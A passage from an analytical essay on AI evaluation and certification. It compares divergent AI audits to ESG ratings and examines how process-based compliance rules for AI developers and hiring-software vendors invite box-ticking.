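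They then worked out where the disagreement came from. Differences in which topics the agencies counted (scope) explained 38% of it, and differences in how much each topic mattered (weight) explained 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement, where agencies assessed the same topic with different indicators. For example, one agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave each year, and another by how many take it to court.

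AI evaluators could easily repeat this. Two of them might agree to include fairness in a certificate and count it for a fifth of the total, while one measures gaps in shortlisting and the other asks a model questions about stereotypes. Agreeing on weights would do little to make their results match. A vendor could then show customers whichever certificate was more favourable.

The analogy with ESG ratings is too pessimistic in one respect. ESG agencies depend heavily on companies' own reports and cannot rerun a company's year to check their results. AI evaluators can often run the same product on the same applications to find out whether they disagree because of the product, the data or the scoring. They can do that only if they publish their methods, which an organisation that sells ratings may be reluctant to do.

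### The risk of ticking boxes

Once compliance brings a certificate, a contract or protection in court, companies will look for the cheapest way to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worry that companies will do no more than the minimum standard requires. A company can hold the required meetings and file the required forms without improving its product.

Process rules, which make up most of the rules now in force or about to start, are especially open to this. Suppose two developers write frameworks under the Illinois law. One promises to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days with every new model, and once allows only 15. The other promises "appropriate external testing" and allows two days. An auditor would find a clear deviation at the first developer and might find none at the second. Developers that notice this will write vaguer frameworks. The state could reduce the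 problem by specifying in more detail what a framework must contain, or auditors could report how demanding each framework is as well as whether the developer followed it.

Outcome rules can also go wrong, since a company can narrow the shortlisting gap between women and men by treating men worse. But this is harder to do when an auditor draws a fresh sample of applications and publishes the shortlisting rates for both groups than when the auditor reads the minutes of a meeting.

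Box-ticking is still better than nothing in some respects. A company that has to keep records creates evidence that a court or journalist can use later, and employees who want to fix a problem can point to a requirement. Without requirements, some companies would run no tests. Box-ticking is most dangerous when a certificate of good management leads a buyer or regulator to stop asking about results.

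The seventh premise currently holds for only part of the market. The largest developers now face legal pressure to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks and, in Illinois, to let someone check that they follow their own procedures. Vendors of hiring software will face the EU's high-risk rules from December 2027 if they sell there, but elsewhere they may have little reason to publish bad results unless customers insist.

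An employer could hold the vendor to its claim under ordinary contract law, without waiting for a standard. It could write the two-point limit into its contract, choose the auditor, require a new test for each version, and reserve the right to cancel if the gap grows. However, the applicants would not be parties to the contract and could not enforce it if the employer decided to overlook a failure.
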